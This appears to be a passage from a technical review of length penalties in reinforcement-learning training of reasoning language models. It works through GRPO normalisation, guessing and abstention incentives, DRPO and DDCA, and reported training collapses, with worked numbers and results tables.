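In *GRPO-LEAD* (April 2025), Zhang and Zuo proposed a direct remedy for guessing. They observed that training with a reward of 1 or 0 raised the share of single attempts that were correct but tended to lower the share of questions the model solved on every attempt. This decline was faster with a length reward but also appeared without one. They blamed the 1-or-0 reward itself because, under a length limit, it makes a guess worth more than an unfinished answer.

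Their reward gives −1 to a wrong answer. A correct one earns $\exp(-\alpha z)$, where $z$ is its length relative to the other correct answers to the same question, in standard deviations. With their setting of $\alpha = 0.05$, a correct answer one standard deviation longer than average earns 0.95. The length factor is therefore close to 1, and the expected reward is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \approx P \cdot 1 + (1-P)\cdot(-1) = 2P - 1$$

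where $P$ is the chance of being right. This turns positive only above 50%, which Zhang and Zuo describe as a deterrent against random guessing.

The table combines their −1 for a wrong answer with the simpler per-token penalty. On the four-option question, thinking now has a higher expected reward than guessing, −0.405 compared with −0.50. Both are negative because both choices are right less than half the time, but a model that has to answer still does best with the less negative one. The advantage calculation subtracts the group's average reward, so whether the rewards are above or below zero doesn't affect the update.

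Scoring wrong answers −1 instead of 0 doubles the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers. Length then counts for half as much relative to correctness, and 10,000 tokens of reasoning need to raise the chance of success only from 25% to 29.4% to be worthwhile. Lowering λ would have a similar effect. For the unconditioned penalty, the equivalence is exact, because the expected reward becomes $2p - 1 - \lambda L$, which has the same best stopping point as $p - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}L$. Without a length term, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the doubling, so rewards of 1 and −1 produce the same advantages as 1 and 0.

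The 50% threshold also does little to discourage the guessing that worried Zhang and Zuo. Their formula has only two cases, correct and incorrect, so an unfinished answer presumably scores −1. A model at the token limit that guesses with a 25% chance of being correct has an expected score of −0.50, which is better than the −1 for not finishing. Zhang and Zuo report that the penalty improved single-attempt accuracy and overall precision. The weaker pressure on length could explain those improvements, but the threshold probably doesn't.

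### When the model may decline to answer

The 50% threshold starts to matter once the model has a third option with a score between the other two. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a negative score $-w$ for a wrong answer. Answering has an expected reward of $P - w(1-P)$, which is positive only when

$$P > \frac{w}{1+w}$$

With $w=1$, the same penalty as in GRPO-LEAD, the model does best to answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%. With $w=100$, which the paper suggests for medical diagnosis, the threshold is 99%. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), the related method TruthRL also sets $w$ to 1, and a developer who later wants a different threshold generally has to retrain the model or switch to another one. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) puts the threshold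 in the question instead. If the user asks for 85% confidence, a correct answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one scores −0.85, so answering has a positive expected score only above 85%. As the paper notes, this incentive does not ensure that the model knows its true chance of being right.

When the option to decline is combined with a length penalty and $w=1$, every choice in the last column of the table has a negative expected reward. In both examples, declining at once, for a score of 0, therefore beats guessing and thinking. The model no longer guesses, but it also stops reasoning about a question it could have solved 30% of the time. The length penalty also raises the chance of success the model needs to prefer answering. After 10,000 tokens, a correct answer is worth only 0.7, so the model needs a 58.8% chance.

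A smaller penalty for wrong answers works better on both questions. With $w=0.2$, the expected rewards on the hard question are −0.14 for guessing, 0.07 for thinking and 0 for declining. On the four-option question they are 0.10, 0.115 and 0. Thinking is the best choice on both, though it beats guessing by only 0.015 on the second. A developer can't choose $w$ based only on how much errors harm users, because $w$ also determines which questions the model tries to solve during training.

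A model can also get stuck declining to answer. If every rollout in a group declines, all the advantages are zero, so the update doesn't push the model to try answering again. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) lists an "abstention trap" and vanishing gradients (updates that shrink towards zero) among the problems researchers have had in training models to abstain.

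### The guarantee from Arora and Zanette

Arora and Zanette prove two propositions about their correct-only reward, which seem to rule out any loss of accuracy. A model that maximises the reward answers every training question correctly, and its average response to each question is at most as long as the shortest correct one. They assume that the model can assign any probabilities to a fixed list of possible responses to each question, and that each list contains at least one correct response. They also consider the exact maximum of the expected reward, ignoring errors from training on a limited number of samples.

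Under these assumptions, the expected reward on a question is a weighted average of the scores of the responses on the list, so it is highest when all the weight is on the response with the highest score. Wrong responses score 0, correct ones score at least $1-\alpha$, which is above 0, and the shortest correct one scores highest. This result depends on the factor for correctness. Arora and Zanette left that factor out of one formula in an early version of the paper, and under that formula the best response would have been the shortest one, right or wrong.

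The shortest correct response to "What is 17 × 23?" is "391". If the model can put all its probability on any response, the best model writes "391" with no reasoning, and it also answers the hardest contest problem with no reasoning. In effect, it is a table of answers. The assumption means that $p(0)$ can reach 1, so reasoning serves no purpose and there is no trade-off between length and accuracy.

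The guarantee fails for a real model, which writes out its reasoning because it can't reliably produce the answer without it. Suppose the model is right 25% of the time when it guesses immediately and at most 27% of the time after long reasoning, and its guesses and reasoned answers have normalised lengths of −1 and +1. With $\alpha = 0.2$, guessing has an expected reward of 0.237 and reasoning 0.231, so maximising the reward favours the less accurate model. Reasoning would still earn the higher reward if it improved accuracy by a larger factor, as the 1.25 limit shows.

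The propositions also assume that the length penalty is a fixed function of length. In the actual reward, as Arora and Zanette acknowledge, it depends on the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the model's own correct answers. At the supposed optimum, every response to a question is the same, so the standard deviation is zero and the formula is undefined. They present the result as applying to an idealised setting, and they found small accuracy losses in some of their trained models.

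Ayoub and colleagues prove a result that covers models that need to reason. They compare only the behaviours available to a given model, all of which may require some reasoning. With a discount close enough to 1, they show that the best of these behaviours has the highest accuracy available to the model and, among equally accurate behaviours, the shortest successful responses. They assume a finite number of behaviours so that a best one exists.

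How close the discount must be to 1 to favor the more accurate policy depends on the question. In one of their examples, two policies always succeed, in three or four steps, and a third always finishes in two steps but succeeds only with probability $p$. Suppose $p$ is 0.9 and the better of the two reliable policies takes four steps a tenth of the time and three steps otherwise. With a discount of 0.95 per step, the reliable policy scores 0.898 and the quick one 0.855. With a discount of 0.9, the reliable policy scores 0.802 and the quick one 0.81, so the less accurate policy scores higher.

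For a finite set of questions, Ayoub and colleagues define the critical discount as the strictest one that any single question requires, which makes it safe for all of them. A per-token penalty is likewise limited by the question that requires the lowest one. In the two examples above, a penalty applied only to correct answers can be as high as 0.083 per 1,000 tokens for the hard question, but the four-option question lowers the shared limit to 0.029. A training set with thousands of questions will probably include some on which long reasoning helps only a little, and a penalty low enough to protect accuracy on those may do little to shorten reasoning on the rest.

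## How comparing answers within a group magnifies a small penalty

Under GRPO, a penalty often doesn't act at the size the developer chose, although the stopping rules above assume it does. This is because group normalisation divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group. If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, their rewards differ only because of length, and the division scales that difference up to a standard size, however small the penalty was.

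With right-or-wrong rewards alone, dividing by the group's standard deviation has a mild effect. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) uses the formula $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ for the standard deviation of a group of $G$ answers with $k$ correct. In a group of eight, this is 0.5 when four answers are correct and 0.33 when one or seven are, so the division multiplies advantages by two to three. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, notes that questions whose answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong therefore get larger advantages than questions whose answers are evenly split. With a length penalty, some groups have a standard deviation that is tiny but not zero, and dividing by it can multiply an advantage by hundreds.

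### When every answer is correct

Suppose four correct answers have rewards of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.85 after a length penalty. Subtracting the average of 0.90 gives advantages of +0.05, 0, 0 and −0.05. Dividing these by their standard deviation of 0.035 gives about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the developer makes the penalty ten times weaker, the rewards become 0.995, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.985. The standard deviation also shrinks tenfold, so the final advantages are the same.

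To see why the coefficient always cancels, write the reward of a correct answer as $1-\alpha g_i$, where $g_i$ depends only on its length. If all the answers in the group are correct, then

$$\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\operatorname{std}(r)} = \frac{-\alpha\,(g_i-\bar g)}{\alpha\,\operatorname{std}(g)} = -\frac{g_i-\bar g}{\operatorname{std}(g)}$$

Arora and Zanette worked through the case in which the rewards are spread evenly between $1-\alpha$ and 1. The mean is then $1-\alpha/2$ and the standard deviation is $\alpha/\sqrt{12}$, so the shortest answer, with a reward of 1, has an advantage of

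$$\frac{1-(1-\alpha/2)}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}} = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$$

By symmetry, the longest answer has an advantage of $-\sqrt{3}$. A correct answer has an advantage of +1.00 when half the group is correct. GRPO can therefore reinforce brevity more strongly on a question the model always solves than it reinforces correctness on a question the model solves half the time.

Arora and Zanette tested the effect by training with and without the division. With it, response length fell rapidly and accuracy fell too. They think the model couldn't adapt to such a large change in length so quickly. Without the division, their strongest penalty ($\alpha = 0.4$) also shortened responses very quickly and reduced accuracy more than the weaker ones did, which fits this explanation.

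### When every answer is wrong

The same cancellation happens when every answer in a group is wrong, if the penalty applies to wrong answers. The table shows the four wrong answers scored earlier under an unconditioned penalty, with coefficients of 0.3, as before, and 0.003.

| Wrong answer | Reward minus average, coefficient 0.3 | Reward minus average, coefficient 0.003 | GRPO, either coefficient |
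|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | +0.113 | +0.0011 | +1.24 |
| 3,000 tokens | +0.053 | +0.0005 | +0.58 |
| 6,000 tokens | −0.038 | −0.0004 | −0.41 |
| 9,000 tokens | −0.128 | −0.0013 | −1.40 |

The shortest failure gets a larger advantage than a correct answer does in a group split evenly between correct and wrong answers. If the penalty applies only to correct answers, the group still contributes nothing. Under GRPO, the asymmetric penalty from Kimi k1.5 would give the 9,000-token failure an advantage of −1.68, whatever the penalty's weight, though Kimi k1.5's own training method doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The cosine reward would instead favor the longest failure, giving it an advantage of +1.37.

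How often a group contains both right and wrong answers depends on the model's chance of answering the question correctly. Lee and colleagues calculate that with 16 answers per group and a 70% chance of success, 99.7% of groups contain both. With a 20% chance, 2.8% of groups contain only wrong answers. The same calculation gives 44% all-wrong groups at a 5% chance and 44% all-correct groups at 95%. A model with an average accuracy of 70% may therefore produce many groups that are all right or all wrong if it finds most questions either very easy or very hard.

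Some training runs suggest that these groups can matter even when the penalty is minute. In *DRPO*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared their method with several others, including ALP (adaptive length penalty), which penalizes every answer per token and more heavily when the group's pass rate is high. They trained ALP with GRPO at coefficients of $10^{-9}$, $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$ per token. At the largest coefficient, an answer of 8,000 tokens loses at most 0.0008, which is negligible in a group that mixes right and wrong answers. Yet the trade-off between length and accuracy got much worse on a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the coefficient rose. Their efficiency score, which adds the share of tokens saved and subtracts ten times the relative loss of accuracy, was −0.39 at the smallest coefficient and −1.40 at the largest. With no tokens saved, a score of −1.40 would mean a relative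 accuracy loss of 14%, and any saving implies a larger loss.

If the coefficient cancelled exactly, all three should have behaved alike in uniform groups. One possible reason they didn't is that implementations commonly add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. When rewards are this close together, the constant can be as large as the standard deviation, which weakens the magnification.

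### Can the advantage grow without limit?

Lee and colleagues base part of their explanation of collapse on this magnification, but they overstate it. They consider two wrong answers with lengths $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ and a reward of $-\beta\ell$. Each reward differs from the average by $\beta|\ell_1-\ell_2|/2$, which is also the standard deviation, so the normalised advantage is exactly 1 in size, as their proposition states. Yet they also claim that the advantage grows to infinity as the two lengths become nearly equal, because the standard deviation approaches zero.

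The last step of the proof is wrong. It writes the advantage as $|\Delta\ell|/(2\sigma_\ell)$, where $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length between the two answers and $\sigma_\ell$ is the standard deviation of the lengths, and then lets $\sigma_\ell$ go to zero as if $\Delta\ell$ stayed fixed. But for two answers $\sigma_\ell$ equals $|\Delta\ell|/2$, so the ratio is always 1. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) makes the more general point that, with two answers, normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference in reward.

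The claim also fails for larger groups. The normalised advantages in a group of $G$ answers average zero and their squares average 1, so none can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$ in size. For a group of 16 the limit is 3.87, reached when one answer's reward differs from the other 15, which are all equal. A single correct answer among 15 wrong ones also gets 3.87. Lee and colleagues list a formal proof for larger groups as an open problem, but this bound rules out unlimited growth.

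Even a tiny penalty acts at full strength in uniform groups. Suppose the model solves a question 20% of the time, and the lengths of its wrong answers have a standard deviation of a fifth of the token limit. With a penalty of 0.01 for a full-length wrong answer, two wrong answers one standard deviation apart in length have advantages about 0.005 apart in a mixed group and 1 apart in an all-wrong group. Only 2.8% of groups are all wrong, but averaged over all groups they contribute 0.028 to the gap, almost six times as much as the mixed groups. With a penalty of 0.3, the mixed groups contribute about 0.15 and the all-wrong groups still 0.028. Making the penalty thirty times weaker therefore reduces the overall pressure only about fivefold, which would help explain why Lee and colleagues saw training collapse even with a coefficient of 0.01.

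The argument may not apply to the runs with small coefficients. Its proof assumes a reward of $-\beta\ell$, which favours short failures, but the formula printed for those runs is $-\beta(1-\ell/L)$, where $L$ is the token limit. This formula penalises the shortest wrong answers most and those at the limit not at all, so it favours long failures. If it is a misprint, the theory may still apply. If the runs used it as printed, the magnified penalty favoured longer wrong answers, so it can't be what shortened them.

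Lee and colleagues also argue that a penalty with a threshold is immune, because a small change in length usually doesn't change the reward. But dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies this kind of penalty too. If two of four wrong answers exceed the threshold and lose 0.01 each, their advantages are −1 and the other two answers' are +1. A better reason to expect stability is that the penalty stops favoring shorter answers once every answer is below the threshold.

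### Why long correct answers can get a negative advantage

Training can make a correct answer less likely even when the penalty applies only to correct answers. A long correct answer has a negative advantage if its reward is below the group's average, whether or not the algorithm divides by the standard deviation.

Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with six answers, three of them correct. After the length penalty, the correct answers score 0.73, 0.60 and 0.20, and the advantage of the longest falls from 1 to −0.17. Li and colleagues say they used Arora and Zanette's formula, but the scores match that formula only if $\alpha = 1$, which is outside its range. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the highest value Arora and Zanette tried, the longest correct answer would score 0.68 against a group average of 0.40, so its advantage would be clearly positive. In Li and colleagues' second example, which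 uses $\alpha = 0.4$ and has eight correct answers out of ten, the longest correct answer has an advantage of −0.02, compared with −0.72 for each wrong answer.

The sign of a correct answer's advantage depends mainly on the pass rate, the share of the group that is correct. The advantage is negative only if the answer's reward is less than the pass rate times the average reward of the correct answers. Under Arora and Zanette's reward with $\alpha = 0.2$, a correct answer scores at least 0.8, so its advantage can be negative only if the pass rate is above 80%.

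The table shows the effect in a group of eight answers. Half of the correct answers take 2,000 tokens and half take 6,000, and the penalty is 0.03 per 1,000 tokens for correct answers only.

| Correct answers | Short correct, reward minus average | Long correct, reward minus average | Short correct, GRPO | Long correct, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | +0.72 | +0.60 | +1.88 | +1.57 |
| 4 of 8 | +0.50 | +0.38 | +1.13 | +0.86 |
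| 6 of 8 | +0.28 | +0.16 | +0.73 | +0.42 |
| 8 of 8 | +0.06 | −0.06 | +1.00 | −1.00 |

Without the division, the short answer's advantage is always 0.12 larger than the long answer's. With the division, the difference is about 0.3 in every row except the last, where it is 2.

Peng and colleagues describe the role of the pass rate as "dilution of the length baseline". For a group of $G$ answers with $n$ correct ones, of average length $\bar L_C$, and a penalty of $\gamma$ per token, the advantage of a correct answer of length $L_i$ is

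$$A_i = \left(1-\frac{n}{G}\right) - \gamma\left(L_i - \frac{n}{G}\bar L_C\right)$$

The second term compares the answer's length with $\frac{n}{G}\bar L_C$, which is below the true average of the correct answers because the wrong ones contribute no length. Peng and colleagues conclude that correct answers pay an exaggerated penalty, especially when few answers are correct. But the first term grows as the pass rate falls, and the same equation can be rearranged as

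$$A_i = \left(1-\frac{n}{G}\right)\left(1-\gamma\bar L_C\right) - \gamma\left(L_i-\bar L_C\right)$$

The length comparison now involves only correct answers, and the remaining term is the same for all of them. The wrong answers don't change the gap between two correct answers, but they make a long correct answer less likely to get a negative advantage, because the shared term is positive as long as the average correct answer earns a positive reward. The shared term is largest on hard questions, so the risk of a negative advantage is greatest on easy ones. Dilution still weakens the push towards correctness, because the average penalty reduces the shared term (by 12% in the table).

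A negative advantage isn't an error in itself. Subtracting a leave-one-out average doesn't change the expected update, and the reward favours replacing a long correct answer that scores below the model's typical answer. The practical worry is that strong pressure against long reasoning on easy questions could shorten it on hard ones, the reverse of the carry-over that Wu and colleagues described.

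### Leaving out the division

The simplest fix is to skip the division, as Dr. GRPO does. Arora and Zanette use the leave-one-out advantage, which also keeps the penalty's effect proportional to its coefficient. In the four-answer example, the shortest answer gets +0.067, or +0.0067 if the penalty is ten times weaker. In Arora and Zanette's runs, stronger penalties steadily shortened the answers but lost more accuracy. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to a set of competition problems shrank from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and its accuracy fell by 1%.

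Dropping the division also makes the updates smaller. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that when one answer in eight is correct, the advantages shrink by a factor of nearly three, and by a factor of up to about ten in groups of 64 to 128. A developer may need to raise the learning rate to compensate.

There is little evidence that removing the normalisation harms correctness. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model of about a billion parameters on school mathematics with no length penalty. Four variants of GRPO reached average accuracies between 49.7% and 53.7%. Dr. GRPO did best, but its lead was little more than the difference between two runs of the same method, and the runs lasted only 80 steps. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that normalisation made little difference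 when rewards were sparse and free of noise, and that removing it helped when they were dense and noisy. A length penalty makes rewards dense, and it can also make them noisy, because small differences in length between correct answers are often accidental.

*GDPO* (2026) keeps the division but applies it to each reward separately before adding the results. It reports that this avoided a collapse seen with GRPO in mathematical training. This could make matters worse for a length penalty, because the length term would have the same scale as correctness in every group, including mixed ones, unless the developer applied a weight after normalising.

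### DRPO: separate treatment of right and wrong answers

Li and colleagues remove the group average altogether. Their method, Decoupled Reward Policy Optimization (DRPO), works as follows:

1. Sample eight answers to a question and split them into correct and wrong ones.
2. Give each answer a score $s_i$, the average log-probability of its tokens under the current model.
3. Give each correct answer a weight that falls with its length: $w_i = \exp(b_i/\lambda)\,/\sum_{j \in C}\exp(b_j/\lambda)$, where $b_i = 1 - L_i/L_{\max}$ and $C$ is the set of correct answers.
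4. Update the model to raise $\sum_{i \in C} w_i s_i - \tau\log\sum_{j \in W}\exp(s_j/\tau)$, where $W$ is the set of wrong answers and $\tau$ is a constant. This raises the scores of correct answers and lowers those of wrong ones.
5. Penalize the update if the new model drifts too far from the old one.

The weights are always positive, so a correct answer never gets a negative signal, and the length of a wrong answer does not affect the weights. A smaller $\lambda$ shifts more weight to shorter answers. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and a limit of 10,000 tokens, correct answers of 2,000 and 6,000 tokens get weights of 0.69 and 0.31. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the strongest setting Li and colleagues tried, the weights are 0.98 and 0.02, so the long answer gets almost no reinforcement.

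In the DRPO paper's tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, DRPO cut the average answer across four mathematics benchmarks from 3,053 tokens to 1,502, with a 2.6% loss in performance. Arora and Zanette's method cut the average from 2,975 to 1,841, with a 7.1% loss. On grade-school problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with DRPO used 77% fewer tokens and lost 1.1%. On the AIME, DRPO's efficiency score was negative for both models at every setting, so it didn't solve the problem of shortening answers to hard questions. DRPO also builds on DisCO, an earlier method that treats right and wrong answers separately, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the length weights from that of the different training algorithm.

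Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) report a less favourable independent comparison in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*. They trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with Arora and Zanette's reward, ALP and DRPO at several strengths, matching the rest of the training setup as closely as possible. Under all three methods, accuracy on mathematics peaked at an intermediate length and then levelled off or fell. They describe the methods as behaving qualitatively similarly, which gives little support to the idea that negative advantages are the root cause of lost accuracy.

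### DDCA: comparing lengths among correct answers

Peng and colleagues keep the group comparison for correctness and add a separate one for length. In Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage (DDCA), published in February 2026, the advantage is $A_i = A_i^{\text{acc}} - \beta A_i^{\text{len}}$, and the steps are:

1. Compute $A_i^{\text{acc}}$ as the ordinary leave-one-out advantage, using rewards of 1 and 0.
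2. Give each correct answer a length score $q_i$ between 0 and 1, using the same normalisation and sigmoid as Arora and Zanette.
3. For each correct answer, subtract the average length score of the other correct answers and multiply by the pass rate:

$$A_i^{\text{len}} = \frac{n}{G}\left(q_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \in C,\, j\neq i} q_j\right)$$

4. Set $A_i^{\text{len}}$ to zero for wrong answers.

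For the mixed group used earlier, with correct answers of 2,000 and 6,000 tokens and two wrong ones, $\beta = 0.2$ gives advantages of 0.71 and 0.62 for the correct answers and −0.67 for both wrong ones. This method does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the length term cannot exceed $\beta$. A long answer in an all-correct group still gets a negative advantage, but a small one. As with Arora and Zanette's reward, an implementation needs a separate rule for groups with only one correct answer.

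The small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 68.1% accuracy on four benchmarks with 6,061 tokens per answer when trained without a length penalty, and 68.5% with 4,908 tokens when trained with DDCA. Removing the pass-rate factor lowered accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 26.5% to 21.9%, but that contest has only 30 questions. When Peng and colleagues computed the length comparison over the whole group, answers on MATH-500 averaged 3,973 tokens instead of 3,248, with about the same accuracy (86.5% against 86.2%). They attribute the longer answers to dilution weakening the pressure for brevity, which is hard to reconcile with their earlier argument that dilution penalizes correct answers too much.

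The DDCA comparison also includes GRPO with a linear length penalty, which lowered accuracy most on the easiest benchmark. Training DeepScaleR-Preview this way cut its answers to grade-school problems from 1,700 tokens to 224, and accuracy fell from 86.9% to 77.2%, compared with a drop from 31.1% to 27.5% on the 2025 AIME. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards may not be the only cause, since the penalty and the algorithm both differ from DDCA's. But magnification in all-correct groups would produce this pattern, because those groups are most common on questions the model already solves.

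## Experiments on which answers should carry the penalty

Lee and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether wrong answers should carry a length term. They trained one small model five times, varying only the term's weight on wrong answers and the random seed, and checked for collapse.

### Five runs of one model

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a reasoning model, on about 15,000 mathematics problems for 1,200 steps, using GRPO with groups of 16. In every run, a correct answer earned 1 plus a brevity bonus that fell linearly from 0.3 for no reasoning to 0 at the 8,192-token limit. The weight on wrong answers was 0, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10, with two runs at 0 using different seeds.

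The model was tested on MATH-500 every 200 steps. At the start, it had 88.8% accuracy and averaged 5,553 tokens per answer. The table gives its accuracy and average answer length during training.

| Step | Weight 0, run A | Weight 0, run B | Weight 0.01 | Weight 0.05 | Weight 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86.2%, 5,142 | 87.8%, 4,753 | 89.2%, 4,666 | 88.0%, 4,793 | 88.2%, 5,111 |
| 400 | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.8%, 2,778 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 86.8%, 3,874 |
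| 600 | 88.0%, 3,937 | 80.6%, 1,634 | 76.0%, 1,598 | 83.8%, 1,823 | 87.6%, 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 67.8%, 970 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 62.8%, 832 | 82.8%, 1,812 |
| 1,000 | 87.8%, 2,571 | 55.8%, 984 | 62.4%, 881 | 56.0%, 594 | 67.8%, 1,392 |
| 1,200 | 84.4%, 2,255 | 59.6%, 591 | 65.8%, 901 | 61.8%, 991 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

All three runs with a nonzero weight on the length term for wrong answers collapsed, even though the smallest weight was one-thirtieth the size of the bonus on correct answers. One of the two runs that applied the length term only to correct answers also collapsed. Lee and colleagues conclude that a length term on wrong answers reliably causes collapse, and that removing it is necessary but not sufficient to prevent collapse.

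Five runs are too few to support this. If the weight on wrong answers made no difference and four of the five runs were going to collapse anyway, the one survivor would still be a correct-only run 40% of the time. Lee and colleagues say that they used few seeds because each run takes about 48 GPU-hours, and that they can't estimate how often a correct-only reward collapses.

The surviving run might also have collapsed with more training. Its answers were still getting shorter at the end, and its accuracy fell by 3.4 points in the last 200 steps. It had already lost more on harder tests. It scored 33.2% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, compared with 55.3% before training. A collapsed run with an unconditioned penalty scored 32.5%. On the 2025 AIME, the surviving run solved three of the thirty questions, compared with nine before training.

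Collapse may be less of a problem for developers than it appears from the final rows. After 400 steps, the correct-only run that later collapsed had an accuracy of 87.8% with 2,778 tokens. The surviving run needed 1,000 steps to reach about the same point. A developer who tested the model regularly and kept the best checkpoint, as Hou and colleagues did with their token caps, could have stopped the faster run at step 400.

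Lee and colleagues also report a possible warning sign of collapse. In runs that collapsed, the share of groups in which every rollout had the same reward rose above 50% about 200 steps before accuracy fell, while in stable runs it stayed below 35%.

### Which wrong answers lost reward

The formula printed for these runs penalizes short wrong answers most, although the theory in the previous section assumes that the penalty is largest for long ones. The same version appears in the general definition, in a table of example rewards and in the appendix, so it is probably not a single typo. Lee and colleagues could still have written it down wrong once and copied it.

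The order in which the runs collapsed fits the printed formula better than the analysis. Lee and colleagues mark the start of collapse at step 600 for the weight of 0.01, step 800 for 0.05 and step 1,000 for 0.10. If the term shortened wrong answers, the run with the largest weight should have collapsed first. If it protected long wrong answers, collapse should have come later at larger weights, as it did. Lee and colleagues attribute the order to random variation early in training, and they could be right, since three runs would fall into this order by chance one time in six.

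If the printed formula is right, something else must have shortened the answers. The obvious candidate is the brevity bonus on correct answers, which was the same in all five runs and which GRPO magnifies in groups where every answer is correct. If the model solved the training questions as often as it solved MATH-500, at least 15% of its groups of 16 would have been all correct at the start. Lee and colleagues explain the correct-only run that collapsed this way, and the same explanation could apply to the other three. A run that penalised only wrong answers would help separate the two causes, but none of the reward formulas they list does this.

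They also trained the model with several published rewards. The table gives the results on MATH-500, at step 1,000 for the reward without a length term and at step 1,200 for the others.

| Reward | Length term on wrong answers, as printed | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | none | 88.8% | 4,091 |
| Unconditioned penalty, 0.3 at full length | long failures lose most | 68.0% | 561 |
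| GRPO-LEAD | none, flat score of −1 | 55.8% | 1,005 |
| ReCut | short failures lose most | 65.6% | 943 |

(ReCut, another method for shortening reasoning, appears here as a reward of 1 divided by the answer's length, with a minus sign if the answer is wrong.)

Lee and colleagues count eight collapses in eight runs with a continuous length term on wrong answers, and one collapse in six runs without such a term. The eight must include GRPO-LEAD, because they name a correct-only run as the only collapse among the other six. But GRPO-LEAD's formula gives every wrong answer the same score regardless of length, so its collapse is evidence against their explanation. The version they tested is also much harsher on long correct answers than the one Zhang and Zuo proposed. It gives a correct answer at the token limit 0.37, while the original gives 0.95 to a correct answer one standard deviation longer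 than average.

That leaves the unconditioned penalty as the only reward in their list that clearly penalizes longer failures more. It collapsed after reaching 86.8% with 3,279 tokens at step 400, but this is one run, and the penalty also applied to correct answers. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025), which studies the same kind of penalty, also warns that a large coefficient may push the model into very short, incorrect answers.

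### What a correct-only penalty costs

Arora and Zanette measured how accuracy changes as a correct-only penalty gets stronger. They trained two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on 3,200 mathematics problems for 100 steps. They sampled eight rollouts per question and did not divide the advantages by the standard deviation. They tested the models on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH500 and the 2024 AIME. In the table, $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty, so $\alpha = 0$ is ordinary reinforcement learning. Each entry gives accuracy and the average number of tokens.

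| Model | Penalty | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | before training | 76.3%, 676 | 84.7%, 5,310 | 32.0%, 16,067 |
| | $\alpha = 0$ | 85.8%, 1,283 | 85.3%, 3,469 | 29.7%, 13,097 |
| | $\alpha = 0.05$ | 85.2%, 774 | 82.7%, 2,818 | 31.7%, 9,399 |
| | $\alpha = 0.1$ | 83.2%, 688 | 81.9%, 2,692 | 32.0%, 11,570 |
| | $\alpha = 0.2$ | 79.5%, 296 | 82.9%, 2,350 | 28.3%, 10,429 |
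| | $\alpha = 0.4$ | 68.9%, 151 | 73.0%, 1,716 | 26.3%, 8,879 |
| 7B | before training | 92.6%, 1,626 | 93.3%, 4,044 | 55.7%, 13,173 |
| | $\alpha = 0$ | 93.6%, 1,346 | 92.7%, 3,340 | 53.7%, 11,725 |
| | $\alpha = 0.05$ | 92.7%, 943 | 92.3%, 3,259 | 56.0%, 10,768 |
| | $\alpha = 0.1$ | 91.7%, 813 | 92.1%, 2,824 | 51.3%, 10,893 |
| | $\alpha = 0.2$ | 88.9%, 249 | 88.3%, 1,978 | 53.3%, 9,209 |
| | $\alpha = 0.4$ | 82.3%, 106 | 83.3%, 1,719 | 51.3%, 9,832 |

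Much of the reduction in answer length occurs without a penalty. Training the 7B model with $\alpha = 0.1$ shortened its MATH500 answers by 1,221 tokens, but ordinary reinforcement learning ($\alpha = 0$) shortened them by 704. Arora and Zanette suggest that this may be because the models had been trained only to imitate R1, without reinforcement learning, or because the training problems were too easy to need long answers. A fair measure of the penalty's effect therefore uses the $\alpha = 0$ model as the baseline.

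In that comparison, the penalty reduced accuracy most on the easiest questions. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the 7B model used 82% fewer tokens on GSM8K and lost 4.7 points of accuracy, while on the AIME it used 21% fewer tokens and lost 0.4 points. The gap was wider at $\alpha = 0.4$, where the model lost 11.3 points on GSM8K and 2.4 on the AIME. The 1.5B model showed the same pattern.

Accuracy fell most on grade-school problems when Peng and colleagues trained with GRPO and a linear penalty. Arora and Zanette found the same pattern without GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, so the pattern can occur without that division magnifying length differences in all-correct groups. A simpler cause can explain it. When every answer in a group is correct, only length distinguishes them, so every update favours shorter answers until the model starts making mistakes. On hard questions, the groups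 usually contain some wrong answers, and the reward gap between right and wrong outweighs the gap between long and short.

The AIME figures are too noisy to rank the penalties. The contest has 30 questions, each attempted 10 times, so the standard error of each accuracy is about 3 points even assuming independent attempts. That is why the 7B model appears to improve at $\alpha = 0.05$ and get worse at $\alpha = 0.1$. Its token counts also fluctuate.

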